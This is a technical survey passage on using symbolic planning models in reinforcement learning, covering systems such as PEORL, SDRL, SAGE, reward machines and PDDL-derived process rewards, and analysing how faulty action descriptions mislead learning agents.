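*PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) uses the rewards that the agent earns to change the plan. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extends this to an agent that learns from screen images. *RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) gives each subtask policy only the facts relevant to that subtask. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models* (Lee, Katz and colleagues, 2022) derives the subtasks directly from the planning model.

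| System | A person supplies | The agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| PEORL (Yang and colleagues) | Action descriptions, a goal, and symbolic states that correspond closely to the learner's own | How to carry out each step, and which plan earns most |
| SDRL (Lyu and colleagues) | Action descriptions and a program that recognises objects on the screen, but no goal | The same, and which steps it can perform reliably |
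| RePReL (Kokel and colleagues) | A goal, actions with stopping conditions, rules for breaking up tasks, and statements of which facts influence which | How to carry out each step from the relevant facts alone |
| Planning-model options (Lee and colleagues) | A complete planning task and a labelling function | How to carry out each step without disturbing other facts |

PEORL estimates the average reward for each symbolic step and gives untried steps a very high estimate so that the planner will include them. After the agent carries out a plan, PEORL adds up the estimates for the plan's steps and has the planner search for a plan with a higher total. It stops when no such plan exists.

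Yang and colleagues tried this on a taxi in a 5-by-5 grid. When the shortest plan was also optimal, a planner with no learning performed best. They then raised the reward for reaching the destination from 20 to 30 if the taxi had passed through a particular cell. PEORL found the detour, while the planner, ordinary Q-learning and a hierarchical learner did not. However, the model already had a fluent that became true when the taxi visited this cell. A user who did not suspect that the cell mattered would have had no reason to include that fluent.

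In a second test, a robot had to open a door by gripping and pushing it. The model included these steps but not the force they required, and the attempt failed if the force was outside a certain range. PEORL learned the right force and failed less often over time, whereas the planner could only try again.

SDRL plans to maximize reward rather than reach a fixed goal. It tracks each subtask's success rate over the last 100 attempts. If the rate is below 90%, the higher level receives a large penalty for choosing that subtask, so the planner learns to avoid it.

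Lyu and colleagues tested SDRL on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and open a door. This takes more than 200 moves, and a standard deep learning agent often scores zero. The planning model had six locations and 13 subtasks. SDRL reached the maximum score of 400 after about 1.5 million samples, while a hierarchical learner without a planner was still unreliable at 2.5 million. The final plan used seven subtasks, and SDRL discarded three others because it could not learn them.

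The success rate is a crude test of whether a step is possible. One subtask, walking from a ladder to a spot beside a moving skull, reached 90% and then fell to zero, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to instability in the learning algorithm. SDRL still dropped the subtask. A low rate can mean that the model is wrong, that the step is difficult or that training has gone badly. Lyu and colleagues prove that the final plan is optimal if the higher level's learning converges, but the reward in this proof includes the penalties. The plan is therefore the best one built from steps the agent learned, and a better plan may exist.

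### Choosing what a subtask can observe or disturb

RePReL speeds up learning by hiding irrelevant detail from each policy. In a taxi task with several passengers, the policy for picking up one passenger needs the taxi's location and that passenger's location, but not the passenger's destination or anything about the others. A person writes statements of which facts influence which, and the program uses them to work out what each policy should observe. Kokel and colleagues show that hiding the rest loses nothing if the statements are correct, but their result does not guarantee that the overall policy is optimal.

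In the office environment, RePReL learned the best policy for delivering mail in fewer than 10,000 steps, while the fixed-sequence method of Illanes and colleagues had not learned it after 30,000. A RePReL taxi that had learned to transport one passenger could also transport two or three without further training, because it used the same pickup and drop-off policies for every passenger.

Omissions are more serious when a subtask's policy receives only the information the user specified as relevant. If the user forgets to write that fuel affects whether the taxi can reach a passenger, the pickup policy receives no information about fuel. Ordinary Q-learning on the full state could have learned to account for it.

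The method of Lee and colleagues needs no separate list of subtasks or stopping conditions. A subtask can start wherever its action's preconditions are true. It stops when the effects are true, along with any preconditions that the action should leave unchanged. During training, the agent receives

r = c₁ × (number of other facts that have changed) + c₂ × (1 if the subtask is unfinished, 0 otherwise)

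where c₁ and c₂ are negative. "Other facts" are those that the symbolic action should leave as they were. In the household model, the recharging step requires `has-key` and does not change it, so a robot that drops the key at the dock pays c₁ on every step until it picks the key up again. This is a penalty, not a barrier, and the agent can still disturb a fact if doing so saves enough time. Nor does the penalty cover anything for which the model has no fluent.

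Lee and colleagues tested two versions in MiniGrid. The version based on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, was the only method to improve consistently in mazes of four and nine rooms. The version based on a form of deep Q-learning made no notable progress even on a simple task with one key and one door. Both used the same planning model, so a good plan could not make up for a learning algorithm that failed to carry out the steps.

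### Models without detail or foresight

The systems so far leave short-range control to learning, but they mostly rely on the model to describe how the task unfolds over the longer term. *SAGE* (Chester, Dann and colleagues, 2022) considers models that describe neither. It calls a taxi driver's road map abstract because it omits steering, and myopic because it doesn't show where future passengers will appear. The map is still useful for planning a route across town.

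SAGE puts a learned level above the planner as well as below it:

1. The higher controller looks at the current state and sets a symbolic goal, such as having the taxi empty and in the top left corner.
2. The planner finds a sequence of steps that reaches this goal according to the model. If there is none, the higher controller receives a penalty straight away.
3. A low-level policy carries out the steps. If one takes too long, the program abandons the plan and the higher controller sets a new goal.

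In the taxi experiments, passengers always appeared near the top left of the map and wanted to go to the bottom right. A planner with the same map delivered each passenger and then waited there for the next one. SAGE learned to drive back to the top left first. It did this on grids of up to 20 by 20 cells, where PPO received too few rewards to begin learning.

The second test was a Minecraft-like world with continuous movement, where the agent had to craft tools to get past obstacles and collect coins. SAGE collected about 65 of 75 coins after 6 million frames, following 40 million frames of training for its low-level skills. PPO averaged about five coins after 50 million frames. A hierarchical learner with the same trained skills as SAGE but no planner often got stuck in the first room. The authors suspect that it wasted materials by performing steps in the wrong order, a mistake that the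 crafting recipes in SAGE's model help prevent.

These results support a fairly specific claim, because the models omitted some things but their information about roads and recipes was reliable. Chester and colleagues did not test SAGE with a false recipe.

### PEARL and the labelling function

*Empowering Generalization for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Planning* (Yang, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes PEARL, a system that removes the learned higher controller. The subtasks follow the order of the plan, and a single neural network learns all of them. Lee and colleagues had already given the controller's role to the planner, so PEARL's more distinctive change is learning the connection between images and symbolic states. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Yang, Das and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 500,000 game images,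 with an additional signal that made the compressed version represent a chosen set of facts. They still wrote the planning model by hand.

In the first rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, PEARL reached an average reward of 800 in about 20,000 episodes and outperformed two hierarchical baselines. Its policies still worked after small changes to object colours. When an object's position changed, PEARL needed more training but learned faster than from scratch.

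The paper attributes PEARL's faster training to the absence of a higher controller. That is plausible, but PEARL also differs from the baselines in other ways, and the three-page paper does not test each change separately. It also gives no rule for abandoning a subtask that the agent cannot learn, which the higher controller did in SDRL. The paper suggests that PEARL could help identify incorrect action descriptions, but does not test this.

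### The assumption that every step is possible

All these methods assume that the agent can learn to carry out the symbolic actions in its plan. Illanes and colleagues state this assumption most precisely. They call a model consistent with the environment if, whenever an action's preconditions are true, the best policy for that action's subtask is certain to finish in exactly the symbolic state the model predicts.

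This combines two requirements that can fail separately. In their Minecraft world, the agent can reach every location it needs, but crossing a tool bench changes the agent's materials in a way the model does not predict. Execution monitoring can often help the agent recover from this kind of failure. It helps much less when no policy can complete an action, because the subtask never ends and the agent never reaches the next step.

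SDRL's penalty and SAGE's time limit let an agent give up on such a step, but not invent a replacement. If every plan in the model includes the impossible step, the planner cannot find an alternative, even when an easy route exists in the environment.

### When faster subtasks make a slower task

A plan can cost the agent reward even if every line of the model is true. Suppose that the office has two coffee machines, and that each move costs 1:

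| | Moves from the robot to the machine | Moves from the machine to the office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Machine B | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The subtask for `get-coffee` ends when `have-coffee` becomes true, and its reward covers only the moves up to that point. So its best policy is to go to machine A, which takes 3 moves instead of 5. The delivery then takes twice as long as it would from machine B. Further training only makes the robot choose machine A more consistently, even though it is the wrong choice for the whole task.

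The higher controller cannot correct this. It can decide when to fetch the coffee but not which machine to use, because the model has only one action for fetching coffee and either machine satisfies it. A partial-order plan doesn't help either, because the problem is where the subtask ends, not when it happens. Q-learning over individual moves would eventually find the 11-move route, because its estimates include the moves needed for the delivery.

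Illanes and colleagues prove a related result. Restricting the agent from free choice among subtasks to a partial-order plan, and then to a fixed sequence, can lower the best achievable reward at each step but never raise it. The proof covers only the best policy under each restriction. Subtask policies trained only on their own rewards can do worse than that, as the robot at machine A does.

One remedy is to give each coffee machine its own symbolic action, so the higher controller can compare complete trips. The agent then has more policies to learn, and the user has to realise the choice of machine matters. Another remedy is to increase the reward for finishing a subtask in a state from which the rest of the task can be completed quickly. This keeps the model short, but the agent needs a good estimate of how long the rest will take before it can learn the subtask properly, so it loses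 some of the benefit of practising each step on its own.

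## Defining the reward by a symbolic goal

Reward shaping needs an existing reward to add to, and most of the subtask methods also get the value of the whole task from the environment. Task specification instead derives this reward from the user's goal.

### From a list of facts to a reward

Illanes and colleagues define a taskable environment as an MDP with a set of fluents P, a labelling function L and a fixed goal reward R. A final-state goal task for this environment is a pair of lists, ⟨G⁺, G⁻⟩, where the fluents in G⁺ must be true and those in G⁻ must be false. An MDP state s is a goal state if L(s) contains every fluent in G⁺ and none in G⁻.

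The program makes every goal state terminal, so that no action can take the agent out of it. It then defines a new reward, r_G, from the environment's ordinary reward r:

- r_G(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + R if the move takes the agent into a goal state
- r_G(s, a, s′) = 0 if the agent is already in a goal state
- r_G(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) for every other move

To have coffee and mail delivered, the user writes G⁺ = {`delivered-coffee`, `delivered-mail`} and leaves G⁻ empty. With the penalties of the office environment, the reward function is:

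| Move | r_G |
|---|---|
| An ordinary move before both items have arrived | −1 |
| Bumping into a wall or stepping on a forbidden cell | −10 |
| The move into the office that completes the second delivery | −1 + R |
| Anything after that | 0 |

If R is 0, a robot that finishes in 20 ordinary moves gets a total reward of −20, and one that also bumps into a wall on the way gets −30. Delivering the coffee alone does not end the task, because both goal facts must be true in the same state.

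G⁻ needs more care than G⁺. If the user adds `visited-A` to G⁻ to keep the robot away from location A, a robot that has been to A once can no longer complete the task, because this fluent never becomes false again.

### Proper policies and three guarantees

The user wants to know that the best policy under r_G achieves the goal. Illanes and colleagues call a policy proper if it reaches a goal state with probability 1 from every state of the environment. Requiring this from every state is a strong condition. With `visited-A` in G⁻, for example, no policy is proper, even if the robot never starts near A.

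*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. A robot stranded with an empty battery, for example, is in a dead end. A single dead end anywhere in the environment rules out a proper policy.

Illanes and colleagues prove three theorems, each for a different choice of rewards and discount factor:

| Setting | r | R | γ | Does a proper policy have to exist? | Claim about the optimal policy |
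|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Always negative | 0 | 1 | Yes | It is proper and has the lowest expected cost |
| Discounted goal reward | 0 | 1 | Below 1 | Yes | It is proper and takes the fewest expected steps |
| Maximum probability | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | It has the highest probability of reaching the goal |

The proof for the cost setting is by contradiction. An improper policy has some chance of never reaching the goal from at least one state. If it never reaches the goal, it accumulates penalties forever, so its expected total reward from that state is minus infinity. A proper policy has a finite expected total from every state, so it is better. Since rewards stop at the goal, the policy with the highest expected total also reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.

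The same reasoning shows why the cost setting works poorly when there are dead ends. If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, every policy has an expected total reward of minus infinity, so the reward can't distinguish a policy that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 1% of the time.

The maximum-probability setting avoids this problem. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, so the expected reward is the probability of success. However, success after ten moves is worth no more than success after ten thousand. In a house without dead ends, every state has value 1, so the correct value estimates are the same for a move towards the goal as for a move away from it. A robot that just picks an action with the highest estimate could wander indefinitely.

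### Does discounting minimise the number of steps?

Discounting seems to offer a compromise because it makes earlier success worth more. The theorem that the optimal policy is proper in this setting is correct, at least when the environment has finitely many states. If a proper policy exists, every state has a value above zero, so an optimal policy cannot settle into a part of the environment where it never earns a reward.

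The claim about expected steps is another matter. Illanes and colleagues infer it directly from the fact that the reward is discounted, but the inference fails when outcomes are random. Suppose that a robot can choose between two routes:

- A corridor always takes 10 moves.
- A shortcut takes 1 move half of the time. Otherwise the robot finds it blocked and needs 21 moves in all.

The shortcut takes 11 moves on average, one more than the corridor. If γ = 0.9 and a reward after n moves counts for γⁿ, the values are:

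- Corridor: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- Shortcut: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.505

The optimal policy takes the shortcut even though it is slower on average, because γⁿ falls quickly at first and then flattens out. The nine moves saved when the robot is lucky therefore raise the value more than the eleven moves lost when it is unlucky lower it. (The value formula of Illanes and colleagues discounts by one fewer move, which raises the figures to 0.387 and 0.561 but doesn't change their order.)

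The claim does hold in deterministic environments such as the office grid, where a policy needs a fixed number of moves from each state and fewer moves always mean a higher value. It also holds in environments with finitely many states if γ is close enough to 1. At γ = 0.99, the corridor has a value of 0.904 and the shortcut 0.900, which is the right order. But how close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment, which the designer may not know. A designer who wants the fewest expected moves in a random environment can instead use the cost setting, with a penalty of 1 for every move.

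Discounting does more harm if the theorem's premise fails. Suppose the unlucky robot on the shortcut ends up in a dead end. With γ = 0.9 the shortcut is still worth 0.45, so the optimal policy takes it and succeeds only half the time, even though the corridor always leads to the goal.

### Rewards that make the goal unattractive

Illanes and colleagues warn against other combinations of r, R and γ. If ordinary moves can earn positive rewards, the agent may keep collecting them instead of reaching the goal, which would end the rewards.

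Combining penalties with discounting can have a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per move forever adds up to only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the only way to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, for a penalty of 10, and then takes one more ordinary move. The total discounted penalty is 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, so with R = 0 the optimal policy is to walk in circles.

A time limit creates the same incentive without any discounting. If the episode ends after ten moves, a robot that stays where it is receives a total penalty of 10, while one that crosses the forbidden cell and finishes the task receives 11. In their experiments, Illanes and colleagues restarted any attempt that lasted more than 1,000 steps. Waiting for the restart would bring a penalty of about 1,000, far more than any sensible delivery route, so the limit was unlikely to do harm there.

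None of the three theorems involves the symbolic actions, which matter once the agent has to follow a plan. Illanes and colleagues prove that the best policy restricted to a plan's subtasks also reaches the goal with probability 1 from any state where a plan exists. Their proof assumes that the model is consistent with the environment.

### Rewarding a sequence of events

A final-state goal describes only the end of the task, so it cannot specify that a robot should patrol locations A, B, C and D in that order unless some fluent already records the order of the visits. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) keeps this record in the reward instead of the environment.

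A reward machine is a small diagram of stages with arrows between them. Formally it is ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is the set of machine states, u₀ is the starting one, δᵤ determines the next machine state from the current labels, and δᵣ determines the reward for that transition. The machine for delivering coffee and mail has five states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
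| u₀: nothing collected | Robot reaches the coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: nothing collected | Robot reaches the mail | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁: coffee collected | Robot reaches the mail | u₃ | 0 |
| u₂: mail collected | Robot reaches the coffee | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃: both collected | Robot reaches the office | u₄ | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine state unchanged and gives no reward. The labelling function only has to recognise three locations, because the machine state records what the robot has already done. The agent chooses its actions based on the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. The reward depends only on the latest transition between these pairs, as ordinary reinforcement learning requires.

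Reward machines can also express constraints on how the agent does the task. In another of the paper's examples, the robot must bring coffee to the office without stepping on any decorations. If it steps on one, the machine moves to a state from which no further reward is possible. A machine can include loops, conditions and alternative orders of steps. But it has finitely many states, so its reward cannot depend on an unlimited count, such as the total number of times the robot has passed the door.

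The learning algorithm for these machines, called QRM, keeps one Q-table for each machine state. Suppose that the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. For every machine state u, the program works out the next machine state u′ and the reward r that this move would have produced, and makes the correction:

Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a) ]

One move therefore updates all the tables, including those for other tasks. For example, a robot that enters the office by accident while patrolling also learns something about deliveries.

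The estimate for the next step comes from the table for u′, so value passes from each stage of the task to the one before it. The value of reaching either coffee machine therefore includes the walk to the office, and QRM avoids the mistake of the subtask policy that went to the nearer coffee machine and made the delivery longer. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that QRM converges to an optimal policy if it stores its values in tables and the number and length of episodes grow without limit. The policy is optimal for the rewards defined by the reward machine, which may not match what the user wanted.

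### Building the machine from one plan or from all of them

Writing a reward machine by hand is laborious, and the writer may impose an unnecessary order on the task's steps. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) instead generates the machine from a planning model. It credits *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019) with an earlier method that uses a single plan.

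Their running example is a Minecraft-like grid where the agent has to build a bridge. An iron bridge needs wood and iron, combined in a factory, and a rope bridge needs wood and grass, combined in a toolshed. The agent can collect the materials in either order, so each bridge has one partial-order plan that covers two sequences. A machine built from the iron-bridge plan has no path for the rope bridge, even when grass is nearby and iron is far away.

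The maximally permissive machine includes every plan that the model allows:

1. A planner finds all the partial-order plans for the goal.
2. The program lists every sequence of actions that these plans permit, which makes four for the bridge.
3. Each partly completed sequence becomes a machine state, identified by the symbolic states that the agent has passed through so far.
4. The machine moves forward when the labels show the effects of an action that comes next in one of the sequences.
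5. Each step costs 1 until the goal facts are true, at which point the machine pays 0 and stops.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because the permissive machine allows everything that a single-plan machine allows.

They also prove that the permissive machine leads to the shortest possible solution if the planning model is "adequate" for the goal. A model is adequate if the goal uses only fluents in the model and some optimal way of doing the task passes through all the labels of one of the plans, in an order the plan allows. A model with no label for grass, for instance, may not be adequate for building a bridge. If it isn't, the machine covers every plan in the model but misses the best one in the environment.

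Varricchione and colleagues tested the machines on building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 by 41 cells and 10 million training steps per map. The permissive machine earned more reward than the pooled results of the single-plan machines on all three tasks, although it learned more slowly, especially on the task with a choice of gold or gem. On one map for that task, the agents ended up as follows:

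| Plans in the machine | Result |
|---|---|
| All plans | Collected the gem in 60 steps |
| Gem only | Collected the gem in 60 steps |
| Gold by rope bridge only | Collected gold in 63 steps |
| Gold by iron bridge only | Had not completed the task by the end of training |

The pooled comparison somewhat overstates the permissive machine's advantage. The maps and starting points were chosen so that different plans were best from different places, and the pool includes plans that suited a map badly. A user who picked the right plan would have done just as well on the map in the table. The permissive machine is most useful when the user can't tell in advance which plan that is. Its drawback is that the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the model.

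Building a reward machine from plans also makes the preconditions and effects of actions part of the task specification. Under a final-state goal, the reward depends only on the goal facts, so a robot is rewarded for building a bridge by any method. A machine built from plans instead requires the agent to produce the events that those plans predict. If the model has an action's preconditions or effects wrong, a robot can do what the user wanted and still receive no reward.

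### Conditions on raw measurements instead of labels

All these methods need a labelling function, and someone usually has to write it for each environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the labels with conditions on the environment's variables. For example, a transition might require 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are the robot's coordinates, instead of a label that means "in the left office".

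Krug and Neider tested one version, QSRM, with machines they wrote themselves. In one task, a robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. QSRM performed identically to QRM when both used the same random seeds. It learned optimal policies in a grid version of the office, and good but not optimal ones when it used neural networks in continuous environments. Ordinary Q-learning did poorly, as did a deep learning agent that received the last 100 states as input.

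Identical results are to be expected, because each condition serves as a label. QSRM conveniently works with standard environments, but a person still has to specify where the offices are. Such conditions are easiest to write when the variables have an obvious meaning, as coordinates and speeds do, and would be much harder to write for the pixels of a camera image.

A second version, LSRM, also learns the machine. It begins with a single-state machine. Whenever the machine's predicted rewards differ from those the agent receives, the program stores the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then searches for a machine with as few states as possible that agrees with all the stored episodes, and training starts again. In the grid office, the learned machines matched the true rewards on every route the agent could take. In the continuous office, the machine whose numerical limits also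 had to be learned was slightly wrong along the edges of the target areas.

LSRM is of limited use for specifying tasks because it needs an environment that already gives the correct reward. It recovers a readable description of a task that someone has defined, so a user with a new task would still have to write the machine or the goal.

### Labelling the reasoning steps of language models

Planning models can also supply rewards for language models. A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning, not just the final answer. Training one requires many scored steps. Human annotators are expensive, and the main automatic method estimates a step's quality from how often a language model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), Pisano and Navigli calculate the scores from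 planning problems written in PDDL.

At each state of a problem, their program samples several actions at random, including some whose preconditions are false. It uses a planner that guarantees optimal plans to score each action, and a template to turn it into an English sentence. Then it takes the first action of an optimal plan and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. The scores are:

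| Category | What the action does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | Its preconditions are false | 0 |
| Dead end | Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | Forces even the best remaining plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | Is valid but belongs to no optimal plan | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Belongs to at least one optimal plan | 1 |

The scale would be a strange reward for a robot, since an action that makes the goal unreachable scores higher than one that cannot be executed. It makes more sense for grading an argument, where a step into a dead end is unwise but still valid, unlike an impossible step. Dead ends are also rare in the data, because several of the domains remain solvable from almost any state.

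The resulting dataset has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains. Pisano and Navigli combined part of it with one of two existing datasets, PRM800k, which human annotators labelled, and Math-Shepherd, which uses the automatic method. They then compared the trained models with versions that had no PDDL data. They also gave PDDL training to a strong existing process reward model. The tests ask for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, and each score balances accuracy on flawed chains with accuracy on correct ones:

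| Base model and existing training data | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Several subjects (MR-Ben) | Unseen planning domain (Rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PRM800k | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama, PRM800k | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Existing Qwen process reward model | 73.5 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

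The paper reports an average relative gain of 13.4% in mathematics, but most of this comes from the Math-Shepherd model. The other three models improved by about 3% on average. Both models trained on PRM800k got better at school-level problems but slightly worse at the hardest of the four mathematics problem sets. The gains in other subjects are larger and more consistent. However, adding the PDDL data roughly doubled the training sets, so some of the benefit may come from having more examples of any kind.

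Pisano and Navigli describe their scores as precise. This is true relative to the PDDL domain, but an error in the domain would carry over into the scores. Their Rooms domain shows how this could happen. An agent has to turn off the lights in several rooms, and each door breaks after the agent goes through it. Suppose two rooms are joined by one door, both lights are on, and the agent is in the first room. If the agent leaves before turning off the first light, it can never come back to do so, so leaving is a dead end and scores 0.25.

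Suppose the domain omits the effect that breaks the door. The planner would then find that an agent that leaves at once can still turn off the second light, return and turn off the first. This takes four actions instead of three, so the program labels the departure suboptimal and scores it 0.75. If the agent instead starts in the middle of three rooms in a row, with lights on at both ends, the real task is impossible, but the faulty domain still allows a plan. Every action in that plan would score 1, including moving through a broken door.

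Human annotators also make mistakes, but these tend to vary from one example to another. A missing effect would distort the scores in the same way wherever it mattered, and running the planner again would give the same scores. The harm depends on whether the English description in the training text mentions the breaking doors. If it leaves them out too, the scores are correct for a slightly different puzzle, and the model can still learn sound reasoning from it. If it mentions them, training rewards the model for ignoring a stated rule. The risk would grow if ordinary written problems were translated into PDDL automatically, which is one of the extensions Pisano and Navigli propose. The original problem would then determine which steps are right, and any condition lost in translation would produce wrong scores.

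## Wrong preconditions and wrong action effects

A planning model can be wrong even when it has a fluent for everything that matters. The user may have put too much or too little into an action's preconditions or effects. Correcting the model then means editing a line or two, with no new fluents. The household model offers an example of four such errors:

| Error | In the model | In the house |
|---|---|---|
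| Missing precondition | `open_door` requires `has-key` | Only the red key fits, so the action also requires `holding(red)` |
| Needless precondition | `charge_door`, the recharging step, requires `has-key` | The dock presumably works without a key |
| False add effect | `pass_through_door` adds `door-ajar` | The door closes behind the robot |
| Missing delete effect | `pass_through_door` leaves `door-open` true | The door closes, so `door-open` becomes false |

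Guan and colleagues do not count the recharging condition among the model's faults, so their simulator may enforce it. If it doesn't, the condition is the kind people write because they picture the steps in a fixed order.

A missing precondition, a false add effect or a missing delete effect makes the model too optimistic, so the planner can return plans that fail when executed. A needless precondition, a missing add effect or a false delete effect makes the model too pessimistic, so the planner overlooks plans that would work.

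### The door that closes behind the robot

In the house, `door-ajar` is true only while the robot is going through the door, and `at-final-room` becomes true only once it is inside. In the model, `pass_through_door` makes both true at once, which is not possible in any state of the environment.

Suppose a designer turns the action into a subtask that ends, with a reward of 1, when both effects are true. The robot can walk through the door repeatedly without ever receiving the reward. If no other moves are rewarded, every entry in the subtask's Q-table stays at zero, so a perfect route through the doorway has the same estimated value as standing still. The subtask also never ends, so the robot never starts `go_to_destination`, even if it is already in the right room and a few cells from the goal. This is why a baseline that learned one policy per symbolic action never succeeded in Guan and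 colleagues' experiments.

The execution monitoring of Illanes and colleagues would detect that the robot is ready for the last step, which requires only `at-final-room`, but it runs only after a subtask stops. A time limit could end the subtask so that the monitor runs. The designer could also have the subtask stop when a single effect holds. The robot learns the step normally if that effect is `at-final-room`, but it learns to stop in the doorway if the effect is `door-ajar`, and a designer who trusts the model has no reason to choose one over the other.

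The same error does little harm to a potential based on plan steps. Take the five-step plan with the red key, a potential of 0.2 per completed step, γ = 0.99, and a potential of zero when the episode ends. The robot earns the usual extra reward for taking the key, recharging and opening the door, which brings its potential to 0.6. When it enters the far room, its symbolic state is not on the plan's list, because `door-ajar` is false. Under the rule of Grześ and Kudenko, it keeps the potential of the last listed state that it visited:

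| Move | Reward if the model were right | Reward in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the far room | +0.192 | −0.006 |
| Move around the far room | −0.008 | −0.006 |
| Enter the green cell, including the environment reward of 1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

The robot misses the signal for entering the room and gets a larger reward at the end. The best policy does not change, but the robot has to find the green cell from the doorway without help. It can still learn the task in principle, although a learner with similar shaping failed to do so in Guan and colleagues' experiments.

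The model also fails to delete `at-starting-room`. This error is harmless for planning, but it would keep the far room off the list even if the door stayed ajar, because the program compares complete symbolic states.

Now suppose that the user wants to hear the robot working in the far room, and so writes the goal {`at-final-room`, `door-ajar`}. A planner finds a four-step plan for this goal, so the user has no warning that it is impossible in the house. Every policy has the same value, whether the reward function rewards success or penalizes each move without discounting, so training does not favor policies that take the robot through the door.

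Here the faulty action description leads the user to ask for something the robot cannot do. If the robot could wedge the door open, the same goal would be achievable, and the robot could learn to wedge the door even though the model has no such action.

### Any key will do

The mistake about the keys leads to a different failure, because the robot completes the faulty step without difficulty. Suppose the yellow key is 4 moves away and the red key 9, and the subtask for picking up a key stops when `has-key` becomes true. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, going to the yellow key is worth 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961 and going to the red one 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. The robot therefore learns to take the yellow key, and further training makes it do so more consistently. The failure appears in the next subtask, when the door doesn't open.

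With the two coffee machines, the same kind of choice made the robot take four extra moves, but here it can make the robot fail the task.

The failure is permanent if the robot cannot put the yellow key down. If it can, the policy for `open_door` could in principle learn to go back, swap keys and return, since a subtask policy may use any low-level move. But it would have to discover this whole sequence with no reward until the door opened, and some of the methods described earlier would make that harder. The subtasks of Lee and colleagues penalise changes to facts that the action should not affect, including which key the robot holds. RePReL might leave the red key's position out of the policy's input, because nothing in the model connects that key with the door.

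A designer can avoid the problem by writing a separate subtask for each key, so that the subtasks end at `holding(yellow)`, `holding(green)` and `holding(red)`. A system that revises its plan, such as PEORL, can then try another key if the yellow one earns no reward. This works because the model's six plans include a correct one. Revising the plan does not help with the subtask that requires the door to stay ajar, because every plan in the model includes that step.

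With reward shaping, the robot's difficulty depends on which key the planner happened to choose. If the plan uses the yellow key, the robot earns extra reward for picking it up and for recharging, then no more because the door stays shut. A robot that goes straight to the red key earns no extra reward, because its later symbolic states all include `holding(red)` and so are not on the list. The shaping therefore draws early practice towards the yellow key and doesn't help the robot learn to use the red one. The shaping takes back the extra reward when the episode ends, so the best policy still uses the red key.

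A potential that depended only on `has-key`, rather than on the complete symbolic state, would reward both keys equally. This would remove the bias towards the yellow key but would not indicate to the robot which key fits.

The error about keys does not change a reward for `at-destination`, but it matters if it affects the user's choice of goal. Suppose the user plans to open the door themselves and sends the robot to fetch a key. Believing that any key fits, they write the goal as {`has-key`}. The robot then earns the full reward for bringing the yellow key, even though it does not fit the door.

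### What each error does under each use

The following table extends the comparison to all four errors. The column for extra reward assumes a correct environment reward and a potential of zero at the end of each episode. The subtasks follow one fixed plan and stop only when all the listed effects are true. The last column covers cases where the error affects the reward, either because the user relied on it when writing the goal or because someone built a reward machine from the same beliefs. Otherwise, a reward that depends only on goal facts is unaffected.

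| Error | Extra reward | Subtasks | Goal-defined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Slower learning | Permanent failure, unless the robot can undo the wrong choice | Success at the wrong task |
| Needless precondition | Slower learning, if any effect | Slower learning and a longer route | Success at the wrong task |
| False add effect | Slower learning | Permanent failure | Permanent failure |
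| Missing delete effect | Slower learning | Permanent failure, unless the robot can restore the lost fact | Success at the wrong task |

"Slower learning" can mean that the robot does not learn the task in the time available, as happened to SARSA with the imaginary door.

A needless precondition does the least harm to shaping, because the robot loses only some early feedback. Suppose the robot recharges before it picks up the red key, which the model forbids. The symbolic state {`at-starting-room`, `charged`} is not on the plan's list, so the potential stays at zero. As soon as the robot takes the red key, its state matches step 2 of the plan, and it earns 0.396.

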